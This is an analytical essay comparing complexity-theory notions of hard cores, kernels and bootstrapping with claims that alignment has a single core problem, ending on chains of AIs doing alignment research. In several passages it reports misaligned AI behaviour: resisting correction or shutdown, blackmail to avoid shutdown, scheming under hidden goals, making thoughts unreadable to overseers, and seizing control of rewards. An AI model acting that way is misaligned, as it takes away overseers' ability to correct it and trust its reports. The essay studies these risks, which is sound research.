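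Impagliazzo wanted the lemma for a new proof of Andrew Yao's XOR lemma, which turns a slightly hard function f into a very hard one. The harder function takes, say, 1,000 inputs and computes whether f outputs "yes" on an odd number of them. If the hard-core set holds 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random inputs all miss it is about 1 in 23,000. When at least one falls in the set, a small circuit can do little better than chance at computing f on that input, and therefore at computing whether the total is odd.

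That argument doesn't require a list of the hard inputs, and the lemma doesn't provide one. The min-max theorem shows that Russell's mixture exists but doesn't give an efficient way to tell which inputs are in it. Sometimes researchers need solvers to fail even with partial information about the set. Hirahara and Shimizu (2022), in *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets*, proved a version in which a solver can query whether other inputs belong to the set, as long as it could have computed f on those inputs unaided.

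The lemma also does not show that everything outside the set is easy. A function on which small circuits do no better than guessing across all inputs still meets the 1 per cent condition, and it has many different hard-core sets.

### Solvers that cannot vote

The proof builds a large solver out of small ones, and its conclusion can be false where this is impossible. *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs* (Lu, Tsai and Wu, 2011) gives an example that can be pictured as an election with 101 voters and two candidates. The input is the list of ballots, and f outputs the winner. Each allowed solver reads one fixed voter's ballot and predicts that this voter's candidate wins.

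Over all possible lists of ballots, each solver is right about 54 per cent of the time, so it errs on far more than 1 per cent. But no common set of elections reduces all the solvers to guessing. The winner always has at least 51 of the 101 ballots, so in any collection of elections, some voter backed the winner at least 50.5 per cent of the time. If "barely better than guessing" means 50.1 per cent, there is no hard-core set. Each solver fails in the elections that its own voter lost. A majority vote over the solvers would be right every time, but it isn't one of the allowed solvers.

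Lu and colleagues found that every known proof of the lemma needs a class of solvers powerful enough to compute a majority. Circuits of fixed depth can't do this, even with gates that count modulo a prime number. For those circuits, they proved that no argument that uses the solvers only through their inputs and outputs can establish the lemma when the standard is close to a coin toss. They also proved that any such argument needs outside information about which solvers to combine. The proof above needs such information too, because it shows that a good draw of 200,000 circuits exists but not how to find it.

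Blanc and colleagues showed that a large loss is unavoidable, so a better proof could at most reduce the factor of 200,000. Their argument again starts from elections. With k voters, a solver that reads half the ballots predicts the winner less than 80 per cent of the time. Yet on every set that contains a fixed share of all possible elections, some single ballot predicts the winner better than guessing does, by an amount of order 1/√k. They then got the same effect for circuits by replacing the ballots with the outputs of hard functions. Kumar has a much shorter proof that covers nearly all circuit sizes of interest. For a standard of 51 per cent, the unavoidable loss is a factor of about 10,000, up to a constant. So a common hard set may exist only for solvers much weaker than the ones known to fail.

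This bears on the claim that failed alignment proposals share one cause. The fact that every known proposal fails somewhere corresponds to every voter being a poor predictor, and is not by itself evidence of a common cause. An argument like Impagliazzo's would have to combine the proposals into one that follows the majority in each case, and then show that the combination still fails. The majority of several training methods is hard to define, because each method produces a different AI system with open-ended behaviour.

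With more than two possible answers, the hard part may not be a set of inputs. Suppose the answer is one of ten digits, and solvers can tell it is a 1 or a 2 but never which. They are right half the time on every large set of inputs, whereas blind guessing would be right one time in ten. So there is no large set on which they do only as well as blind guessing, even though part of the answer is hidden from them on every input.

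*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) measures this kind of difficulty by adding noise to the answers until no solver in the class can tell them from random digits. The less noise it takes, the harder the function. In the digit example, the noise can keep each answer one time in five and otherwise replace it with one of the eight digits other than 1 and 2. If the solvers could compute the function exactly, the noise could keep only one answer in ten. A hard-core set is a special case. If a yes-or-no function has a 2 per cent hard-core set, replacing the answers on the other 98 per cent of inputs with coin flips is enough to make all the answers look random to the solvers.

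### What preprocessing leaves behind

Parameterized complexity measures difficulty by a chosen number as well as by the size of the instance. Its version of the hard part is the kernel, which is what remains of an instance after efficient preprocessing, if the size of what remains depends only on that number. A kernel is more practical than a complexity core or a hard-core set because it comes with a fast procedure for producing it.

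The standard example is vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that together touch every edge. In Mount's party example, this means leaving k people off the guest list so that no two remaining guests are enemies. The problem is NP-complete because the remaining guests form an independent set.

Suppose we want a vertex cover of size at most k = 10 in a graph with a million vertices. Sam Buss noticed that any vertex with more than 10 neighbours must be in the cover. If it were left out, all of its neighbours, at least 11 vertices, would have to go in to cover its edges. So we put that vertex in the cover, delete it along with its edges, and look for a cover of size at most 9 in the remaining graph. The rule now applies to any vertex with more than 9 neighbours. We also delete vertices with no edges.

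When the rule no longer applies, every remaining vertex touches at most 10 edges, so 10 vertices can cover at most 100 edges. If more than 100 edges remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, there are at most 110 vertices, with up to 10 in the cover and up to 100 at the other ends of their edges. There are about 5 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 vertices out of 110, compared with about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 10 from the original million.

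Different reduction rules leave different kernels. *15.2.1. Vertex Cover*, a textbook section, adds a rule for a vertex with a single neighbour. The neighbour goes in the cover, since it covers their shared edge and perhaps others. According to *15.3.1. Vertex Cover*, a later section of the same book, crown reduction leaves at most 3k vertices, and linear programming leaves at most 2k. For k = 10, that means 30 or 20 vertices instead of 110, and 20 vertices have only about a million subsets to check. All these rules are sound, meaning that the reduced instance has a solution exactly when the original does. A vertex that survives one set of rules may disappear under another, so its survival doesn't mean it belongs to the problem's one true hard part.

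If someone says that X is the part of alignment that will remain after ordinary engineering, they are describing a kernel. The claim depends on what counts as ordinary engineering, and it needs an argument that the engineering is sound, so that solving X would solve alignment. A researcher with better tools might be left with a smaller or different X.

The choice of parameter matters as much as the rules. A path of a million vertices, each joined to the next, has a smallest cover of 500,000 vertices. No vertex has more than two neighbours, so with k = 500,000 Buss's rule never applies and leaves the whole path in place. Another parameter is the number of vertices one must delete to destroy every cycle, which is 0 for a path because it has no cycles. In *Polynomial Kernels for Vertex Cover Parameterized by Small Degree Modulators*, Majumdar, Raman and Saurabh cite a kernel by Bart Jansen and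 Hans Bodlaender whose size is at most proportional to the cube of this second number, so by that measure the path has essentially no hard part.

For some problems, no efficient preprocessing leaves a small kernel. One is deciding whether k groups of mutually joined vertices can cover all the edges of a graph. The best known rules leave up to about 2ᵏ vertices, and unless P = NP, every kernel for this problem grows exponentially with k. At k = 30, 2ᵏ is about a billion, so the rules are not guaranteed to shrink a graph of a million vertices.

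## Claims that one problem is the core of alignment

Alignment researchers use the idea of completeness to warn that an apparent shortcut contains the whole problem, or to recommend that most of the effort go into one subproblem. Both uses depend on a reduction, but researchers often don't state its direction.

### Friendly AI-completeness

Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete", by analogy with NP-complete, for problems so broad that an AI able to solve one could presumably solve all the other major problems in AI. "Friendly AI" was an early name for a superintelligence that reliably acts on human values. In *Fai-Complete*, Altair, Costanza R and Sotala call a problem "Friendly AI-complete" if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI.

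People mostly used the term to argue against shortcuts, especially the "oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions. Somebody has to build an oracle AI, and it may be wrong or dishonest, unlike the oracles of complexity theory, which are right by definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle must be Friendly AI-complete if people can ask it "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?"

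Altair and colleagues retell the argument with a different question, "What should I do?", which changes the reduction. Yudkowsky's version takes a single call. Someone types the question and runs the program that comes back. Their version is more like Cook's kind of reduction because it takes many calls. A person asks what to do, does it, and asks again, so the result depends on a long series of correct answers, and the process can go no faster than the person.

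Both versions are sufficiency claims (alignment ≤ oracle). They imply that a correct oracle is at least as hard to build as an aligned AI, which is why Yudkowsky took the argument as a warning. The converse (oracle ≤ alignment) is easy to show, since an aligned superintelligence could also answer questions. But similar reasoning shows that curing cancer reduces to alignment, so the equivalence in the definition adds little to the sufficiency claim.

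The argument depends on the oracle answering correctly. To name the right program, it must understand "the right thing" as people mean it. An oracle that answered every chemistry question perfectly but replied "I don't know" when asked for that program would not be Friendly AI-complete by this argument.

Yudkowsky's second argument applies more widely. He argued that even answering questions takes goals, though people miss this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing one. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide what to learn, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. Those decisions require a powerful search for things that serve some end, and such a search can have side effects. The designers couldn't prevent these by giving an infinitely bad score to any effect on the world other than the answers. A spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby objects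 through gravity, so every option would get that score, and the AI could not use the rule to choose between them.

This second argument gives a reason to think that oracles and Friendly AI share hard problems, but it doesn't show completeness because it provides no way to turn one into the other. The same is true of the argument Altair and colleagues report about "tool AI", which would only calculate and never decide anything by itself. Such a tool would still have to choose how many resources to use and how to present its results, and those choices could be catastrophic. This makes a safe tool hard to build, but it doesn't show that someone who had one could build everything else.

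### Whether a narrower question-answerer escapes

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader named Shane proposed a much more limited machine. It would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt. People would then look up the probabilities they wanted. He compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the machine searched through arbitrary programs for one that predicted its data well. It might pick a program that predicts well because it contains a self-improving AI. Shane agreed that this could be a problem and turned instead to simpler statistical methods, such as context tree weighting, which predicts each symbol from the few before it. Yudkowsky then asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws, because one that couldn't would fall well short of what he meant by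 an oracle. Shane guessed that the simplest version could not, but thought this general kind of machine might do well in the financial markets.

The argument that an oracle is Friendly AI-complete does not apply to Shane's machine, because the machine is too weak to answer the question the argument depends on. Today's language models fall between his two versions. Developers use a fixed procedure to train them to predict text, but the result is a huge program that nobody wrote or fully understands.

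*A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser 2012) considers advisors, question-answerers and predictors, and argues that many proposed designs are either unsafe or Friendly AI-complete. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* restricts the oracle as far as possible, in a dialogue between Alice, who wants a safe oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding holes in her designs. Alice ends up with a sealed machine that only writes proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A checker reads each proof, outputs a single bit indicating whether it is valid, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. A machine that could also suggest which theorems to prove would be more useful, but Bob objects that it could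 then steer the design of future AIs.

A comment on the dialogue notes that Alice's machine is equivalent to a good satisfiability solver. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is in NP, because a proof is quick to check. So even a machine that solved an NP-complete problem would not obviously solve alignment, since somebody would first have to write a formal statement whose proof would help.

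*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* is a reply to the claim that machines for proving theorems would not help at all. Its author later estimated that only two or three of the listed uses were practical with systems likely to exist before superintelligence. One objection was that most of the uses assumed people could state the relevant goals formally.

Alice's example has since come true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alignment remains unsolved, as Bob would have expected. But the episode is poor evidence about the safety of Alice's design, because Alpöge worked for months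 with a general-purpose AI that was not in a sealed box.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* takes the more moderate view that oracles are not particularly safe but are strictly safer than general AIs. This is compatible with the completeness argument, which concerns how hard it is to answer every question correctly. An oracle with mistaken values could still be less dangerous than an agent with the same values, because a person reads its answer before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he returned to the idea about once a year, out of respect for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's interest in it, to ask how much safety it would provide.

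### Rival cores

By 2022 researchers were also using the idea of a core problem to decide what to work on. That year a group of trainees under the alignment researcher John Wentworth debated what the core was before choosing a project, and published their competing answers as a list. The table lists six of these answers and the kind of claim each would have to support.

| Proposed core | What a solution would provide | Kind of claim |
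|---|---|---|
| Specifying values | A precise statement of what people value that survives an AI's hardest efforts to optimize for it | Sufficiency, if getting an AI to follow the statement is easier |
| The pointers problem | A way to aim an AI at anything in the world, even making diamonds | Necessity; sufficiency only once someone has chosen a safe aim |
| Distribution shift | Goals that carry over to situations unlike those in training | Both |
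| Ontology identification | A translation between an AI's concepts and ours | Necessity |
| Deception | A way to prevent or detect AIs that behave well only until people deploy them | Necessity, for AIs that understand their own training |
| Non-agentic AI | A system that can solve alignment without acting like an agent | Sufficiency |

The group gave "cruxes" for most candidates, statements that would support treating that candidate as the core. One crux for the candidates about specifying goals is that getting an AI to pursue a well-specified goal is easier than specifying the goal, or would be solved by progress on specification or by the right architecture. This is a claim about a kernel, in the previous section's sense.

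The group settled on distribution shift, by which they meant the problem of pointing an AI at the right goal in unfamiliar situations or under extreme optimization. They liked it because it helped explain several other problems on the list. That is a reason to find the description useful, but it doesn't reduce those problems to distribution shift. Almost any failure of a system that passed its tests happens in a situation that differs from the tests, so the term may cover the other problems only because it is so broad.

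Opinions about which parts of alignment are routine have also changed as tools improved, just as better tools for vertex cover left a different part of the problem to solve. According to *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, some researchers think that value learning, in which an AI works out what people want, solved the specification problem in theory over a decade ago. They think the hard part is getting an AI to pursue any chosen objective at all. This view spread as it became clear that language models have detailed knowledge of human values.

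### Soares's hard bit

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks that "every viable alignment plan will probably need to grapple with" the problem that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment.

Suppose a company trains its AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept being shut down and give good answers to moral questions. The training goes well, but then one system's abilities begin to extend far beyond it, to physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and he expects that the good behaviour will not extend along with the abilities. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and hunger and sexual desire led them to do this well enough. When humans became able to understand what they had been selected for, they did not adopt it as their own goal, and they invented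 condoms.

Soares also explains why he expects training to instill capabilities more reliably than the intended goals. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same skills of forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans, because these help with almost any goal. No comparable pressure pushes an AI toward the particular goals its developers intended. A capable system with some other goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, which works against any training to accept it.

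He does not claim that solving this problem would be enough for success, which he expects to require clearing social and political hurdles as well as technical ones. He calls the problem "slightly upstream" of others that he also considers core, such as directing an AI at a chosen task and keeping it open to correction. If "upstream" means that a solution would make those problems easier, the relation is weaker than a reduction.

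In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares uses this necessity claim to judge other people's research. If every solution to alignment contains a solution to X, a plan with no way to solve X is incomplete. But many research proposals are meant as parts of a plan, and a part can be useful without solving X. The claim also covers only plans that lead to a sharp left turn. A civilisation that stopped before building systems that would undergo one would, in Carlsmith's terms, avoid the problem without solving it.

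Critics dispute that a sharp left turn will happen, arguing that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, or that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they invented culture, which AIs already have access to through us. Soares left these objections mostly unanswered and conceded that his view is inconvenient to test, since he expected little further warning before the turn. He said that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he did not say which ones. Without a list made in advance, there is no way to tell whether an achievement such as proving the Riemann hypothesis would count.

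### Armstrong's "almost sufficient"

The researcher Stuart Armstrong claims that solving one problem, concept extrapolation, is necessary and sufficient for solving alignment, or nearly so. AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview with him, introduces it as the problem of extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations. Physicists did this with "mass" when they learned about special relativity. An AI that sorts pictures by whether they contain a hot dog would have to do it when it saw a new combination of sausage and bread.

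Armstrong's argument for necessity starts from a task that Yudkowsky had proposed: put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without killing everyone as a side effect. Armstrong argues that an AI couldn't do this safely without first learning human values, because it can't avoid affecting the world and so must know which effects matter. Suppose its work slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits in a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. People care about the killing and not about the orbits, so an AI needs human values to tell a large effect from a small one. It will also have to extrapolate those values to situations unlike any it has learned from.

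A commenter objected that this proves too little. Any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values, and even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a lot. The commenter suggested having the AI behave like a well-meaning personal assistant who asks when unsure, which takes some knowledge of what people want but not a full account of human values in every strange case. Another commenter answered with cases where asking is harder than it sounds. In one, a friend sends the user a new moral argument, but a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. To decide whether to pass the message on, the assistant would have to distinguish an honest argument from one designed to manipulate, which looks like concept extrapolation again. So it is plausible that an AI needs some of this skill, but the argument doesn't establish that it needs all of it.

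Armstrong originally wrote that learning human values, including how to extend them, was necessary for alignment, and that he felt it was almost sufficient when combined with some basic information about values. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a later guide to the series, describes the same argument as showing "that concept extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient". The guide presents his impression as something the argument shows, and replaces learning values with the narrower skill of extrapolating concepts, without a new argument for either change.

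"Almost" also needs explaining. An AI might extrapolate human values perfectly but not act on them, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well without trying to fulfill them. To support the claim that extrapolation is almost sufficient, Armstrong would need a separate method for making an AI act on the values it extrapolates, and would have to show that finding this method isn't most of the problem.

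### The hard core as a learning problem

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* contains the most detailed of these arguments. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The post argues that every approach to alignment faces the same obstacle, and it aims to describe that obstacle narrowly enough to make the problem simpler. It adds that finding a complete problem might not make alignment simpler, because many problems may be "complete for unclear reasons". Super Mario Brothers is a good example of such a problem from complexity theory.

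The post first defines alignment as building one person's preferences into a smarter machine. This definition is too easy to satisfy, because the machine could scan that person's brain, run the copy, and let the copy pause the world whenever it needs time to think. Brain scanning is decades behind AI, so the post adopts a harder definition, in which a machine must quickly learn to share a person's preferences without damaging them. The argument that this is hard has three premises.

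The first difficulty is that the relation between the machine and the person is too complex to write down, since nobody can give a formula for a particular human being. Under a simpler rule such as "obey whoever has access to this terminal", the machine has an incentive to seize the terminal and become its own master. A commenter suggested that ordinary language can pick out a person far more compactly than a formula, and that developers already train language models on written principles. The author replied that further reinforcement learning tends to shift what the model's words mean toward whatever earns reward. The author thus concedes that words can help identify the person, and the difficulty becomes keeping their meaning fixed.

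The second premise is that the machine must learn the relation by interacting with people. A picture is enough to show whether it contains a cat, but no snapshot shows everything a person wants, and there are too many possible situations to learn about passively. The machine would therefore have to become competent before it could learn what people want, and perhaps before it could learn to care. Language models are evidence against the first claim, because they learned much of what they know about human preferences from text alone. The claim about caring may still be true. The author first says that competence "may be a prerequisite" for caring, but a few sentences later calls it a strict prerequisite for alignment. The argument depends on the stronger version, since a machine that learned to care first would have no motive to resist correction.

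The third premise is that a competent learner can interfere with its own correction. Engineers normally cope with unreliable learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This works because people remain in charge of the repairs. A superintelligent system could prevent those repairs, so an early error might become permanent. The author adds that, according to a result in reinforcement learning theory, a learner in some environments can't explore enough to guarantee the best eventual behaviour without making catastrophic mistakes.

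Together, the premises support the claim that solving alignment requires solving this problem. The author admits that proving this would require showing that the problem affects every known path to a solution, and considers two paths that might avoid it. One is to build systems that only predict, which the author expects to interfere less with their training but be much less useful. The other is legibility, which means making an AI's thoughts readable so that people can understand its plans and intervene.

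The author doubts that legibility avoids the problem, because a competent system with bad aims has a reason to make itself unreadable. Developers could watch for the first signs of this, go back to an earlier version and train again, but the author calls that a softer form of training the system to hide its thoughts. How serious this is depends on how many training runs are bad. Suppose that a tool catches 90 per cent of bad runs and never flags a good one, and that developers restart until a run passes. If half of all runs are bad, about 9 per cent of those that pass are bad, but if 99 per cent are bad, the figure rises to 91 per cent. Legibility could therefore help a great deal if bad runs are not the usual result, but the post does not estimate how common they would be.

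The post contains no matching argument for sufficiency, and one passage undermines the claim. Theories of reinforcement learning assume that the learner pursues its reward, and a capable learner can get more reward by taking control of whatever provides it. Making such a learner more robust would not make the reward the right one. The author suggests that an ideal version would reduce the core to an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, but thinks that fully formalizing the core may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

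*The Hammer and the Nuke* attempts part of this formal work. It uses an existing mathematical model in which an adversary corrupts a learner's rewards, and treats "wireheading", where an AI corrupts its own reward, as the case where the adversary and the learner are on the same side. It concludes that the relevant methods are those that guarantee the system's behaviour won't change when the reward does. Training against sample attacks doesn't guarantee this. The essay makes the link to robustness more precise, but only for wireheading.

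### Many failures and one cause

The post's initial reason for expecting a single core is that "such an expansive graveyard of failed proposals suggests a common culprit". The post doesn't mention Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, so the comparison is this report's own. As in the election example, proposals can all fail for different reasons, so the argument depends on how likely so many failures would be without a common cause.

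Suppose a successful plan must clear ten unrelated obstacles, and any given plan has a 70 per cent chance of clearing each one. Fewer than 3 per cent of plans would clear all ten, and the chance that fifty independent plans all fail would be about 24 per cent. If a common cause made failure certain, that chance would be 100 per cent. Fifty failures therefore favour a common cause over separate obstacles by a factor of only about four. Someone who initially thought a common cause four times less likely than separate obstacles would now consider the two about equally likely.

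The two explanations differ more sharply about what happens when plans are combined. If the obstacles are unrelated, then with ten obstacles and fifty plans, it is almost certain that every obstacle is cleared by at least one plan. Researchers would already have the parts of a solution and would need to combine them, much as a majority vote combines poor predictors into a perfect one. If the obstacles share a cause, the combined plan would fail where its parts did. The post's discussion of legibility is a small test of this. It considers adding a second method to reinforcement learning and argues that the original problem returns. A convincing case for a common cause would need many such combinations.

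Another way to tell the explanations apart is to suppose that someone has solved the proposed core. In the example with ten obstacles, removing one raises a plan's chance of success from 2.8 to 4 per cent. If there were a true core, removing it should make most of the failed plans succeed.

### Several cores, or none that is enough

One reader of the post commented that there are "several core problems" and linked to a partial list. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recounts three separate reasons, which its author gave in early 2024, why AIs might acquire bad goals. The estimated chance of a catastrophic problem was 5 to 10 per cent from scaling up models trained on text, 10 to 15 per cent from further training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 per cent from training on long tasks that involve influencing the world. If the three are independent, the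 chance of at least one is between 32 and 43 per cent. On those estimates, the third is the best single target, but completely removing it would still leave a chance of between 14 and 24 per cent, so it isn't a core in the sense of sufficiency.

Großmann (2026) raises a different objection in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that even if every AI system were aligned, the society they formed with people might not be safe, because "alignment does not compose". For example, a public agency that invites comments on a new rule relies on comments taking effort to write. If AI assistants help everyone file hundreds, the agency can't cope, even if each assistant does exactly what its user intends.

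He cites several experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and found that organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but private messages between the agents sometimes led them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group.

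Großmann acknowledges that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The groups may have exposed flaws that their members already had. So the experiments show that current safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker conclusion than his general claim about aligned systems.

His objection applies mainly to claims that solving the core would be sufficient. Most of the proposed cores concern one AI at a time, so even a complete solution might not meet a standard such as Carlsmith's, which is about whether a civilisation keeps control. The objection doesn't refute claims that solving the core is necessary, because a safe society might still need each of its AIs to be aligned. Someone could also define alignment for whole groups and look for a core of that problem. Großmann replies that the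 same difficulty returns when groups interact with institutions and other groups, so people would have to establish alignment again at each level. He doesn't show that each level is as hard as the one before.

He also considers the reply that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. He answers that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society can build on one another and cross thresholds. That is a good reason to keep watching for trouble after deployment, but it does not establish how likely a society of well-aligned AIs would be to end in catastrophe.

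## Delegating alignment research to AI

The cores proposed so far are problems for people to solve. Several AI companies have instead bet on building one trustworthy AI that does alignment research about as well as a human expert, then letting it align its successors. This is a sufficiency claim, that aligning a superintelligence reduces to aligning one AI researcher of roughly human ability.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed the plan in 2022. He argued that a complete solution might be beyond what humans can find, but that humans might not have to find it. A system no smarter than the best experts could still work faster and try many more ideas. Judging an idea is also often easier than thinking of one. The system wouldn't need access to the open internet. Leike's main worry was that an AI able to do this work might speed up AI research in general even more than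 alignment research.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) adopted the goal of delegating alignment research to AI. In July 2023 the company announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which gave itself four years to align superintelligence this way, according to AXRP episode 24 (2023). Leike has since moved to Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he still wants a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. By then Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code.

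Other companies have similar ambitions for AI research as a whole. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Google DeepMind reports less progress. According to FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

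### The plan as a chain

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set the plan out as a sequence of agents. Agent 0 and its human colleagues gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly pursue a hidden goal. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan has four premises:

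- Present methods can align the first agent.
- People can check its research.
- Each agent can align one slightly more capable than itself.
- Errors don't build up along the chain.

This has the form of a proof by induction, with a starting case and a step that repeats. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent 1 is going to do research too, people must be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2, in addition to Agent 1 not scheming.

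Leike's evidence about the first agent comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour from a model and another grades the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits between May and November 2025. Harmful conduct by models acting as agents, which had included blackmail to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero after fairly simple additions to their training. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

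### Gentry's bootstrapping

Cryptography has a proven example of a limited system extending its own capabilities step by step. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without being able to read it. A hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company and get back an encrypted answer that only the hospital can open. Researchers suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody had a workable scheme for arbitrary computations until Craig Gentry found one in 2009.

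Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains the idea with a simpler scheme that shows the difficulty. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds a small number, called the noise, to a random multiple of 101. The noise is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. So 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, or 5 + 4 × 101 = 409. To decrypt, the key holder measures the distance to the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether it is odd or even.

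Multiplying 710 by 409 gives 290,390, which is 15 above the nearest multiple of 101. Since 15 is odd, this decrypts to 1, the correct product of 1 and 1. Multiplying by 409 again increases the noise to 15 × 5 = 75. The result is now closer to the next multiple of 101, which is 26 away. Since 26 is even, the result decrypts to 0, which is wrong. Real keys are far longer, but the noise still grows until decryption fails.

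The hospital could clear the noise by decrypting the result and encrypting it afresh. Gentry (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, showed how the cloud company can do this without learning anything:

1. The hospital makes a second pair of keys and publishes its first secret key, encrypted under the second public key.
2. The company takes a noisy ciphertext and encrypts it again under the second public key.
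3. It runs the decryption procedure on these two encrypted inputs. The output is the original message, encrypted under the second key only.

The procedure removes the old noise but adds new noise, so it helps as long as the new noise is smaller.

Gentry called a scheme bootstrappable if it can evaluate its own decryption procedure plus one more logic gate. A scheme that could evaluate only its decryption procedure could keep refreshing encrypted messages but never compute anything with them. With the extra gate, it can refresh, apply a gate and refresh again. Any circuit can be built from NAND ("not both") gates, so a bootstrappable scheme can be extended to circuits of any chosen depth.

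A circuit with d layers needs d + 1 public keys, with each secret key encrypted under the next public key. The security guarantee weakens only in proportion to the number of keys. To handle circuits of any depth with a single pair of keys, the hospital has to publish its secret key encrypted under its own public key. The proof must then also assume that publishing this doesn't help an attacker, which lecture notes from MIT call circular security.

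Gentry's initial scheme couldn't evaluate its own decryption procedure, which was slightly too deep. Gentry made the procedure shallower by having the sender do some of the work in advance, which required another hardness assumption.

### What is missing for alignment

The alignment counterpart of "decryption plus one gate" would be an AI that can align a system as capable as itself and has enough ability left over to align a slightly more capable one. Nobody knows how to test whether an AI has crossed that threshold. Gentry could count the layers in a circuit and bound the noise, whereas alignment researchers have audit scores but no measure of misalignment with a proven limit below which the next step works.

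The threshold for delegation may also rise with each generation of agents. Gentry's decryption procedure is the same at every layer, so a scheme that can refresh once can keep refreshing. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to become harder to assess as agents grow more capable, so even if one agent can vouch for its successor, the successor may not be able to vouch for the next.

The refreshing step works because the secret key determines exactly what the message is. An AI chain would need an equally definite record of what people intend that every agent could consult directly. If Agent 5 learns people's intentions from Agent 4's interpretation of them, it may inherit Agent 4's mistakes and add its own. Gentry's method also cannot recover a message once the noise has grown too large. Refreshing the ciphertext with noise 75 would produce a clean encryption of the wrong bit. Similarly,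 a false research result that passes review looks as sound to the next agent as a true one.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that nobody detects, and the chain has 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, the risk at each step would have to fall to about 1 in 390. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real risk.

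Halving the gap between agents doubles the number of steps, so it helps only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half. Forty steps with a 1 per cent risk each have about a 67 per cent chance of all succeeding, which is about the same as for twenty steps with a 2 per cent risk each. Failures that people notice matter less, because people can then stop and try again.

Independence matters within a step too. If ten checks each miss a scheming agent half the time and fail independently, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 cases. A 10 per cent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and miss it together raises that risk to about 10 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. Even if each paper is right given its assumptions, the overall assessment could be badly overconfident.

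Dependence between steps can also raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If every step relied on the same test, and that test had a 2 per cent chance of being useless and otherwise never failed, the chain would have a 98 per cent chance of success however many steps it had.

### What AI researchers have achieved

Anthropic has run the experiments closest to a single link in the chain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people might have to train a superintelligence using only their own. They measured the share of the performance gap that each method recovered. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 when trained on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 recovers half the gap, a score of 0.5.

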